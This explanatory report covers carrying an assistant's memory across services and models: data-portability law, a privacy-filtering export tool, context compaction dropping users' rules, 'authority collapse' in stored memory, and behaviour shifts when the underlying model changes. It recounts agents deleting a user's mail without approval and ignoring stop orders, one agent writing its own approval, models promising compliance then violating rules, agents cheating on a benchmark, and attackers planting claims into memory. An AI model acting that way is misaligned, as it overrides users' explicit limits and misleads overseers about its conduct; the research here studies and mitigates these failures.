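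Neither Anthropic nor Google gives a figure for how much of a user's memory survives an import, and no independent study appears to have measured it. Users' own reports can't provide that figure, because although DeepakNess could notice the unexpected entries, users notice a missing entry only if they remember what should be there.

The closest evidence comes from Goyal and Ray, who measured how much information was lost when one small model wrote notes for another. Most of the loss happened when the first model wrote the notes, which suggests checking the old assistant's summary first. Their results can't be used to estimate the percentage lost when moving between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which use much stronger models and different prompts.

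### Choosing what to move

Importing the chat archive avoids relying on the old assistant to select what to pass on, but it gives a second company all eight months of Hanna's chats, which is a privacy problem. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models, though the user can delete them.

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes an all-or-nothing choice for users who switch assistants. They can move everything, including details of a health scare or a family argument, or move nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, released a tool called Selective Memory in 2026 to address this problem.

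Selective Memory reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file and uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, finances or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and the tool then produces a cleaned file for the new service. It runs entirely on the user's own device, so no additional company sees the archive.

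Simple rules are easy to inspect, but they can miss a sensitive conversation that contains none of the expected words. They can also flag something the user needs. For example, the tool might correctly mark Hanna's allergy as health information. If she then removed every flagged conversation, the new assistant would not receive the one health fact it should have, or a mail rule from the same chat. Blacking out single passages is safer than dropping whole conversations, but it takes more reading.

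For now, users need the programming language Python to run the tool and must review conversations one at a time, which rules out many ordinary users. CDT calls it a demonstration meant to prompt the big AI companies to act. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that exporting chats can be dangerous in a conflict zone, because a phone holding a readable record of them could be searched at a checkpoint. It also says that information about religion or protest activity may be riskier there than the categories CDT chose.

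Other software could make the old assistant's self-report unnecessary. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes Context-use, an open-source program from the Initiative's affiliate Fabric that turns a full ChatGPT archive into background for a personal AI agent on the user's machine. A model or program still has to select what matters from the archive, but the user keeps the original and can repeat the selection if something is missing.

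### What the law gives a departing user

In the EU, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, and to pass it on to another company. They can have the old company send it directly where that is technically feasible. The right covers only data that a company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, not data it holds on other legal grounds, such as legitimate interests.

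The EU's right to data portability covers only personal data that someone has "provided" to a company. In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities interpreted this to include what people enter and what a service observes about their use of it, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from this, such as a credit score. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) applies the same distinction to assistants and concludes that the text they generate often falls outside the right.

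Hanna typed her allergy and her mail rule, so her messages about them are covered. A profile entry about her impatience with long answers, which the assistant inferred from her reactions, probably isn't. It is less clear whether an entry like "allergic to nuts" is covered. She could argue that it repeats what she provided, while the company could argue that its model generated it. Either way, she can get the original message, but she would have to find it among eight months of chats.

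Specialists disagree about whether portability should stop there. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) holds that portability shouldn't extend to inferred data. A company can argue that such data is partly the product of its own methods, and that handing it over would let a competitor benefit from that work.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, want existing data-rights laws "pushed to their limits" to make AI memory portable. They also propose letting users keep this memory in a hub they choose, which different assistants would read from and write to. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that the law's basic approach still favours service providers over individuals. They want the law to treat data as fundamental to a person's identity.

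The narrower view fits the current guidelines better. The wider one has a good practical argument, because the inferred profile would be the hardest part of an assistant's memory for a user to rebuild. Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, gives European users another route to that profile, since it covers personal data whether the person provided it or the company inferred it. Hanna can therefore request a copy of her profile, but the company doesn't have to deliver it in a format designed for transfer or send it to a rival.

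California's privacy law also requires businesses to provide consumers' data in a usable format and allow its transfer "without hindrance", according to New America's *The Data Portability Act*. The law explicitly counts inferences used to build a consumer's profile as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose such inferences on request.

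None of these rights requires the new company to accept the data. The GDPR encourages compatible formats but doesn't require them, so a user in Paris can have a legal right to a chat archive and still be unable to import it into Gemini. A common format would remove one obstacle, and the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* offers a specification for exported conversations that covers messages, context and metadata.

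## Keeping a user's constraints when the history is summarised

An assistant can also lose a user's rule when the model and the company stay the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that gives a language model access to its user's mail, calendar and other services, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started wiping her personal mail and carried on after she had twice told it to stop (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). Yue said she rushed to her computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

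The setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost when a summary replaced the conversation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her, so the evidence for the cause is her own account. Researchers have since produced the same failure under controlled conditions.

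### How compaction hands over a task

An agent works in a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model returns either an answer or a tool call, such as one to list the next 25 emails. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. One user request can take dozens of rounds, and every result makes the conversation longer.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex summarises a conversation once it passes a threshold set below the size of the context window. Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, replaces the history with that summary, and continues working. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode also use summaries, though Claude Code first tries steps that take less computation, such as shortening long tool results.

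Compaction is therefore a handover, even though the same model may continue afterwards. The full transcript usually remains on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Going back to the transcript for every new question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 costs about $13 and takes more than 26 minutes. So the model writes the summary once, before anyone knows what the user will ask next. If the summary describes a half-finished clear-out but omits the need for approval, the model cannot tell from its new context that a rule is missing.

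### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues modelled their mailbox test on Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the conversation at 100,000, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. Deletions took effect at once, so only the model's compliance protected the mail. After compaction, a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or something similar and never approved a deletion.

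The agent deleted no mail in any of the 100 sessions before its history was summarised. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. One of these summaries also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

The researchers then repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. With the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. A reminder doesn't help when the model disobeys a rule that is already in its context. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

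The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but its percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases. There were therefore only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule. The model is also far weaker than the ones behind today's leading assistants.

### Five kinds of constraint

Wang and colleagues built a larger test, ConPACT, to find out how general the problem is. It divides constraints into five kinds, with three examples of each.

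| Kind | What it governs | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant may do | Draft my emails but don't send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Don't write my phone number into any file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Use metric, not imperial |
| Output | The form of the reply | Reply in bullet points only |

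Hanna's mail rule belongs to the first kind, her metric units to the fourth and her short answers to the fifth.

The researchers inserted each of the 15 rules into 150 long histories: 50 of ordinary chat, 50 of an agent using tools and 50 of web research. In the main test, the rule appeared in the user's first message. After compaction, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the shortened history still contained the rule. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

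On average, 17% of the rules survived across eight methods in three settings, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the eight methods used GPT-5.4-mini, on histories of 220,000 tokens, and it did much better than the rest. Excluding its results, the average is about 6%. Two methods write no summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes the less informative words, and both lost practically every rule.

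A rule inserted into somebody else's conversation may look out of place, which could make a model more likely to drop it. Wang and colleagues therefore also took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues (reports of software problems), along with records of coding agents working on those issues. Most methods kept more of these rules than of the inserted ones, partly because the agents sometimes repeated a rule as they worked, but no method kept more than 28.6%.

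Effective retention, (*c* − *n*) / (*u* − *n*), corrects for rules that the model follows by luck. In the tool-using histories, gpt-oss-120b picked the obedient reply 46.1% of the time when it had never received the rule (*n*), 60.7% after compaction with OpenClaw's prompt (*c*), and 98.4% when the rule was placed after the summary (*u*). Effective retention is therefore (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or 0.28. The 60.7% compliance rate overstates how well the rules survived, because the model would have reached 46.1% without them.

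Compaction accounts for only part of the missing 0.72. Even with the complete history and the rule in its first message, the model picked the reply that obeyed the rule only 65.1% of the time, or 0.36 on the same scale. A rule 100,000 tokens back is hard to apply, whereas *u* measures compliance with a rule placed just before the question.

Compaction seems to do more damage when the model can act freely than when it chooses between two replies. In a test with six of the rules, the model wrote its own answers and called tools. Of the cases that could be judged, it complied in 73.4% with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 27.8% without the rule. This result is more relevant to an agent with access to a mailbox.

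### What makes a rule more likely to survive

Retention in the tool-using histories depended heavily on their length, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens and falling as the histories grew. The summaries hardly grew with them. One model wrote 672 tokens on average for a history of 10,000 and 857 for one of 100,000. Summarising earlier should therefore preserve more each time, but it also means summarising more often, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it preserves more over a whole session.

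A rule's position in the history also affects whether it survives. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of the rules survived when they came in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. This is probably because the request for a summary comes at the end of the history, close to a late rule. When the researchers halved the histories, retention of rules from the first message rose to 59%, while retention of rules from the last message barely changed. The low retention of early rules is a problem for users, who naturally set rules at the start of a job.

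Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. Repeating it helps up to about the tenth repetition, and the benefit has levelled off by the 30th. Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of a rule raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% with OpenClaw's prompt, and from 9.1% to 22.0% with a prompt published by Anthropic. Opening with "For the rest of this session" helped almost as much, but using both phrases added little.

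The choice of summariser makes the largest difference, but its effect is not predictable. With OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.0% of the rules in web research and 6.7% in chats. With Anthropic's prompt, which covers the current state, next steps and anything else useful, the same model kept 26.0% in web research and 28.3% in chats. A developer who tested OpenClaw's prompt only on research tasks would have missed its poor results in chats.

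Telling the model to keep the rules isn't enough either. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a Qwen model.

The models tended to keep preferences best and process rules worst, though they sometimes lost action rules as easily as process rules. Hanna's preference for metric units would probably be more likely to survive a summary than her rule about mail.

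### Keeping the rules outside the summary

A more reliable approach is to keep the user's rules separate from the summary of the work. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message as it arrived for an instruction meant to last. If the model found one, it wrote the rule as one sentence, with a short quotation as evidence, and the software added it to a list. At compaction, the software placed the list after the summary. The model that writes the summary never handles the list, so it can't drop anything from it.

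The list contained 90.3% of the rules in the chats, 93.7% in the tool-using histories and 95.1% in the research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Reading all the user messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds, and nobody had to retrain a model or change the summariser.

The extractor did worst on action rules, missing 17.3% of those in the chats. These figures don't count any rules it recorded by mistake.

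Some important rules may not qualify for the list. Under the extractor's prompt, an instruction qualifies if it would still apply when the user raised something unrelated several turns later, and instructions for the current task are excluded. Hanna's rule never to delete mail without approval would qualify. Yue's instruction not to act yet concerned one inbox, so the extractor could reject it, even though losing that kind of instruction prompted the research. The rules in the controlled test all began with "For the rest of this session", which made them easy to recognise.

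The extractor adds new rules and skips duplicates but never removes a rule. As with an exact archive, the model would have to work out whether a rule that Hanna once lifted still applies. Dating each rule would help, as would a page where she can delete entries.

The software could instead keep everything the user wrote. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a method that selects old messages instead of summarising them and always includes every message from the user. According to the paper, Codex's default method also keeps the user's past instructions alongside its summary. On a set of coding tasks, RECAP roughly halved the history sent with each call, at similar quality, but the tests measured whether the tasks succeeded, not whether the user's rules were followed.

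Keeping every user message takes little space when an agent mostly works alone. In the tool-using histories of Wang and colleagues, the user wrote about nine of the 120 messages on average. In the chats the user wrote half of the messages, so summarising only the rest would save much less space. The model would also have to find the rule among all the other messages, whereas it would be easy to find in a separate list.

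Users can apply the same idea by hand. After Yue's inbox incident, OpenClaw wrote her instruction into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, as Tom's Hardware explains. Hanna's standing instructions serve the same purpose. For deletions, though, she would be safer with software that blocks the action until she approves it, which the mailbox in the experiment lacked. Such a block works even if the model has lost the rule or ignores it.

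### When one summary follows another

A long job can go through many compactions, and each new summary draws on the one before. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries will lack it too unless someone restates it or the agent finds it in a file. Codex displays a warning that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how well summaries keep a user's constraints during jobs lasting several hours. One of their tests, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild a program from a working copy whose source code it can't see. The instructions include three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although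 the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. This difference may explain some of the rise over time, because the two GPT models probably produced most of the late summaries. They averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold.

Task scores hardly reflected any of this. Salle and colleagues varied the point of compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, which made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. But on one test, which involved reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction came earliest.

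The scores stay level because an agent that builds a program saves its work in files, so it can reread any detail of the code that the summary omits. The rule against using the internet appeared only in the first message, so the agent could not recover it from a file. An agent can also break the rules without lowering its score, which counts how many tests the finished program passes. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules.

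These runs don't show that losing a rule causes cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the rule to be lost, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

The same researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. They found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% of them appeared in the next summary. Summaries omitted only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone.

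The overall rate of 81% is far above ConPACT's 17%, largely because the two studies count different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints described the product itself, which Wang and colleagues would treat as the task, not as a side constraint. About 64% of the two kinds closest to Hanna's mail rule survived. The sessions also came from a different product with different models, and the users' rules belonged naturally to the conversation. ConPACT's average is probably too pessimistic for a good current assistant, but losing about one in three rules at a single compaction would still be too high a rate for a rule that protects someone's mail.

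### When a suggestion becomes a decision

Rewriting a history can also add permissions that the user never gave. Suppose Hanna's assistant once offered to delete newsletters after 30 days, and she didn't reply. If a model later stores "Hanna deletes newsletters after 30 days", the entry looks like her decision. A successor that reads it could delete her newsletters and appear to be following her wishes.

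*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this *authority collapse*. The stored text keeps a claim but loses the information about who made it, and so seems to permit more than its source did. This can happen even when the claim is true. A calendar tool may correctly report that Tuesday at three is free, but that doesn't mean the user wants a meeting then. An attacker could also plant a claim in an email or web page and wait for the assistant to store it as the user's own.

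The AuthMem-Bench test consists of 350 pairs of customer service histories for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. The user states the claim in one history, but in the other it comes only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The later action is right in the first case and forbidden in the second, so a model that can't tell the two apart will fail one of them.

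Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memory with each of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other one avoided it only by storing none of the unauthorised claims. Across all combinations, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 8.2% with their source intact, and stored 17.8% in a form that gave them too much authority. This last group made up about two-thirds of the unauthorised claims that the models stored.

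Instructions to the summarising model help more with this problem than they did with lost rules. When the researchers marked claims for the models to keep, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority in the summary. Telling the models to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed cut this to 9.9%, and the models still kept about as many claims as before.

The next test gave seven models memories directly and measured how they acted on them. When the text gave no source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they acted on a claim about equally often whoever had made it. Naming the source in the text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A general warning that memory might be unreliable lowered both rates to about 26%, so the models acted less often but were no better at telling forbidden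 actions from permitted ones.

Labels stored separately from the text worked much better. Each memory was labelled *authorized* if it could support a user's decision or instruction, *attested* if a trusted source had asserted it, or *unendorsed* if it was only background until the user approved it. With correct labels, forbidden actions fell to 5.8% and permitted ones rose to 53.9%. When the text also named the source, forbidden actions fell to 2.7%.

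In real use, an assistant has to produce the labels itself. In the complete test, a model identified the message that best supported each memory. A fixed rule then labelled the memory *authorized* if that message came from the user, *attested* if it came from the assistant and *unendorsed* if it was a tool result. With labels, the agent took the forbidden action in none of the 350 cases, compared with 59 (16.9%) without them. It completed 140 permitted tasks with labels and 139 without.

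In Hanna's case, the entry about newsletters would be labelled *attested* because the idea came from the assistant, so it wouldn't count as permission to delete anything. Her own rule would be labelled *authorized*. The labels depend on the message's role, though, so if she pasted someone else's email into the chat, the system might treat its contents as authorized by her.

Labels can't restore claims that the memory writer left out. Before the complete test reached any action, the memory writer had lost 94 of the 350 claims that users had stated themselves. An assistant with perfect labels could still delete Hanna's mail if her rule never reached its memory. It would need labels to avoid mistaking other people's suggestions for her decisions, and a separate list to make sure her own instructions are included. Zhan and colleagues tested labels on stored memories, and Wang and colleagues tested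 the list on compacted conversations, but neither group combined the two.

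## Whether a new model obeys the same instructions

Even if the new model receives every word the old one had, including Hanna's mail rule, it has different weights, so it may act differently on the same text.

### One set of instructions, three models

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to three models with public weights: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The instructions consisted of a persona and a short memory. The persona described a business assistant that never bends the rules, with principles such as "Pressure is a signal, not a command". The memory recorded three times the assistant had refused to cut a corner, for example when a manager wanted to skip a verification step.

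The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark that covers 12 regulated domains. Each task describes a workplace situation, states the company's rules and offers several actions, only some of which comply. Kang and colleagues used one scenario per domain in eight versions, pairing each of four conditions (no pressure, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule doesn't apply) with two prompts, one of which added an explicit order to comply.

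In every run, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it the scenario, and then challenged its decision. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final decision complied.

Each model performed 96 tasks five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs across all models. In the *baseline*, it received the persona and the memory. The *reload* condition repeated the baseline in a fresh session to measure *re-run variation*, or how much an unchanged assistant's results differ when the test is repeated. The *naked* condition removed the persona and memory but kept the company's rules. The *anchored* condition added a note that the backend had changed but the assistant's identity and values had not, and that the assistant should return to its documented principles if it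 noticed any drift.

| Model | Compliance at baseline | Difference on reload | Effect of persona and memory | Effect of the added note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 93.8% | 0.5 points | −0.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Gemma | 97.1% | 0.8 points | +5.8 points | −1.4 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | 0.2 points | +1.2 points | −0.6 points |

Compliance differed by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, both more than re-run variation could explain. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was within that variation. If a company moved from Gemma to GLM without changing its instructions, the share of runs with a violation would more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

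The persona and memory, which urged the model to take rules seriously, clearly helped only Gemma. Gemma complied least often of the three models without them and most often with them. GLM followed the company's rules, which stayed in the prompt throughout, about 94% of the time with or without the added text. A company that wrote this text for Gemma and saw it work would have no reason to suspect that it would have almost no effect on GLM.

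### Why asking the new model tells you nothing

All three models scored at least 4 out of 5 for stated commitment in every run, even without the persona, and their baseline averages ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. The *say-do gap*, Kang and colleagues' term for the share of runs in which a model promised to comply and then didn't, was 6.2% for GLM, 2.9% for Gemma and 5.5% for DeepSeek. Because every model always promised, these figures are the same as the violation rates, and the promises didn't help predict which runs would contain violations.

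If Hanna asks her new assistant whether it will check with her before deleting mail, it will almost certainly say yes, even if it sometimes deletes mail without checking. Asking for the exact wording of her rule might reveal more, since it would at least test whether the model has the rule, but Kang and colleagues didn't try such questions. To learn what the assistant does, she would have to watch it work on mail she wouldn't mind losing.

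Adding an anchoring note that told the model to stay the same didn't help either. Compliance rose for some models and fell for others, by 1.5 points at most, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The researchers tested only one general note, so a more specific one might work better.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence is stronger for the difference between GLM and Gemma than for the one between Gemma and DeepSeek. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6.2 points for the first and from 0.1 to 5.3 for the second. Kang and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, which raises the odds that a difference looks real by chance. The second difference would probably not remain statistically significant after a correction.

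The close match between GLM and DeepSeek also deserves some caution. The study compares only their averages, which can conceal negative flips.

All the runs used the same generic persona and a memory the researchers wrote. A memory built up by one of the models might transfer better in one direction than the other, as Goyal and Ray's notes did. The models also chose actions from a list instead of carrying them out. The rules were company policy, and training probably prepares a model better to defend a regulatory check than one person's wish to review her newsletters before they go out. Results for personal rules could therefore be worse, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for Hanna's.

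### Habits carried over in the history

In that experiment, no other model had written any of the text. A real history contains many pages of the old model's work, which a successor may imitate. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Model, Old Habits* with shopping, travel planning and web search tasks. Each task had several linked sessions, so later purchases, for example, had to fit earlier ones and the remaining budget. One model handled the first sessions, and another took over with the full record, including the first model's written reasoning.

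The researchers measured imitation using habits such as the number of words in a search query. For each habit, they compared the average for the new model with its own history (*own*), the average for the old model (*old*), and the average for the new model with the inherited history (*inherited*).

shift = (*inherited* − *own*) / (*old* − *own*)

If the old model used ten words per query, and the new one normally uses four but uses seven after the handover, the shift is 0.5. A shift of 1 would mean the new model had fully adopted the old one's habit.

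The habits included checking the user's limits. With its own history, the larger Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and verified its choices more often than the small Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both about as rarely as the small model. The small model did both more often after inheriting the large one's history. A user who upgrades could find that the better model is no more careful with a spending limit than the old one, even though the limit is still in the text.

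Choi and colleagues then tried summarising the history at the handover. When the large Qwen model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with a summary. When the small model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with a summary. When the models switched repeatedly, the best general approach was to summarise only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the stronger model took over. This beat passing on the full history in all 16 settings tested.

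For a typical upgrade, this advice conflicts with the evidence on compaction, because a summary that removes bad habits can also remove the user's rules. Keeping the rules word for word in a separate list and summarising the rest might avoid both problems, though Choi and colleagues didn't test this. Imitation may also be less of a problem with commercial models. Much of it disappeared when the researchers removed the old model's reasoning, and the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't release their raw reasoning through standard interfaces.

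### Instructions tuned for the old model

Users also adjust their instructions to the model they have. If Hanna's old assistant rambled, she may have written "be brief" in three places, and a model that is already concise might then answer her in fragments. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) lists earlier studies in which the best prompt for one model was not the best for another, even within the same model family. Recent experiments better show how much of a prompt's benefit carries over to a new model.

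In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used software that rewrites a prompt or adds worked examples, then keeps the version that helps a model solve the most chess puzzles. They then gave the best prompts from seven models, unchanged, to other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

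How much a prompt helped the model it was tuned for was a poor predictor of how well it would work on other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, but its prompt made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only pick from a list of legal moves, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best method of tuning a prompt directly for DeepSeek averaged 16.3%.

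*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports a mean gain of 3.5 points on programming tasks when a model used advice distilled for it, and 1.3 points when it used advice distilled for another model. The difference varied widely by task. For predicting which error a program would raise, the gain fell from 6.0 points to 4.4, but for predicting a program's input, a gain of 3.5 points became a loss of 0.7.

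Very short instructions seem to transfer worst between models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) kept shortening the worked example in a prompt while a given model still produced the same output, then tried the shortened version on five other models. With randomness set to zero, the version made for Gemma 2 9B, about 90 tokens long, reached 96.7% accuracy on the others. The version for Llama 3.3 70B was only about 29 tokens long, and the other models averaged less than 50% accuracy with it. A version shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B gave no usable output on any other model.

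The study covers a single task in formal logic, and in some cases a switch helped. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 90.8% with its own shortened example and 100% with those of three other models. Still, the pattern suggests an easy precaution. If Hanna's old assistant had learned to work from a note such as "mail: ask first", she should write it out as a full sentence before she switches.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no reading questions and measured how much each deletion shifted the model's answer. Across pairs drawn from 11 models, the median agreement (r², where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Trimming a user's instructions could therefore change one model's behaviour but not another's, even if both had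 behaved alike before.

### How well different models follow a user's preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models follow preferences that a user has stated outright. In its benchmark, PrefEval, the user states a preference, talks about other things for a while, and then asks a question whose obvious answer would conflict with that preference. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers on restaurants for travellers, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences.

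| Model | After 10 turns | With reminder | After 300 turns | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

These models are long out of date, so their scores matter less than the differences between them. After 300 turns, the reminder almost solved the problem for o1-preview and did nothing for the other two. The persona in Kang and colleagues' experiment likewise helped one model a lot and another not at all. Reminders also led to a new kind of error, in which a model correctly mentioned the preference and then recommended something that violated it.

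Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, ran a similar comparison with newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All of them did worse as the history grew longer and when users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them. The models' scores were high and close together on multiple-choice questions, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored far higher than the others when the models had to write their own answers.

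Guo and colleagues suspect that models can guess the right option without knowing the preference. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so the right one stands out. Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks may therefore understate how much behaviour changes when a new model writes mail or calls tools itself.

Preferences that the user never stated outright are the least likely to survive a change of model. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found that versions of GPT-5 got only 40–55% of such cases right. Across the OpenAI models tested, accuracy was lower still when a preference went against the stereotype for people like the user, which suggests that the models partly guess from what is typical. A new model could therefore seem to know a typical user well but misjudge an unusual one whose history is just as complete.

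Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, gave several models the same long histories, based on anonymised social media activity. They also replaced the full history with written notes that the software updated over time. The scores below are percentages.

| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, notes | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
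| Show more or less of a topic, as the user asked | 77.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| Keep up with a changed preference | 73.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| Leave out personal details where they are unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| Stay silent when there is no reason to interrupt | 47.2 | 48.0 | 85.2 | 81.0 |

When given the full history, the two models followed a user's request about topics equally well. But a person who switched from GPT-5.5 to Gemini would get an assistant that brought up unwelcome personal details more often and interrupted much less. A single score for "following preferences" would not predict both changes.

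The notes made GPT-5.5 worse at leaving out personal details and made Gemini better at it, so a memory format that worked well with one model may not suit its replacement. If a provider changes the model and the memory format at the same time, it can't tell which one caused a change in behaviour.

### Allergies and other personal safety needs

Ordinary safety tests check whether an answer would be dangerous no matter who received it. A recipe for almond cake passes, although it could put Hanna in hospital. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark for this kind of risk, because existing benchmarks relied on general standards.

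Research on medicines suggests how a model can have a fact like Hanna's allergy and not use it. *MedGuardBench* (2026) contains 5,001 scenarios involving 87 common medications, in which the right verdict depends on the patient. The paper tested general models, safety filters and medical models with and without the patient's profile. Removing the profile hardly changed the accuracy of models that had no extra training. The medical models contained knowledge about drugs but made little use of the patient's details when judging whether a drug was suitable.

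Models trained to use the profile were 12 to 20 points more accurate than models trained in the same way without it, and they raised far fewer false alarms. But users can't retrain a commercial assistant, so they have to find out whether it uses the information it has about them.

Hanna could check whether the new assistant acts on her nut allergy by comparing answers, much as the researchers did. She could ask it for a week of desserts several times with the allergy in its instructions and several times without. A single nut-free menu wouldn't show that it followed the instructions, because many desserts contain no nuts anyway. If nuts turn up about as often in both sets, the model isn't acting on the allergy even when it's in the instructions.

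## Moving preferences held in model weights

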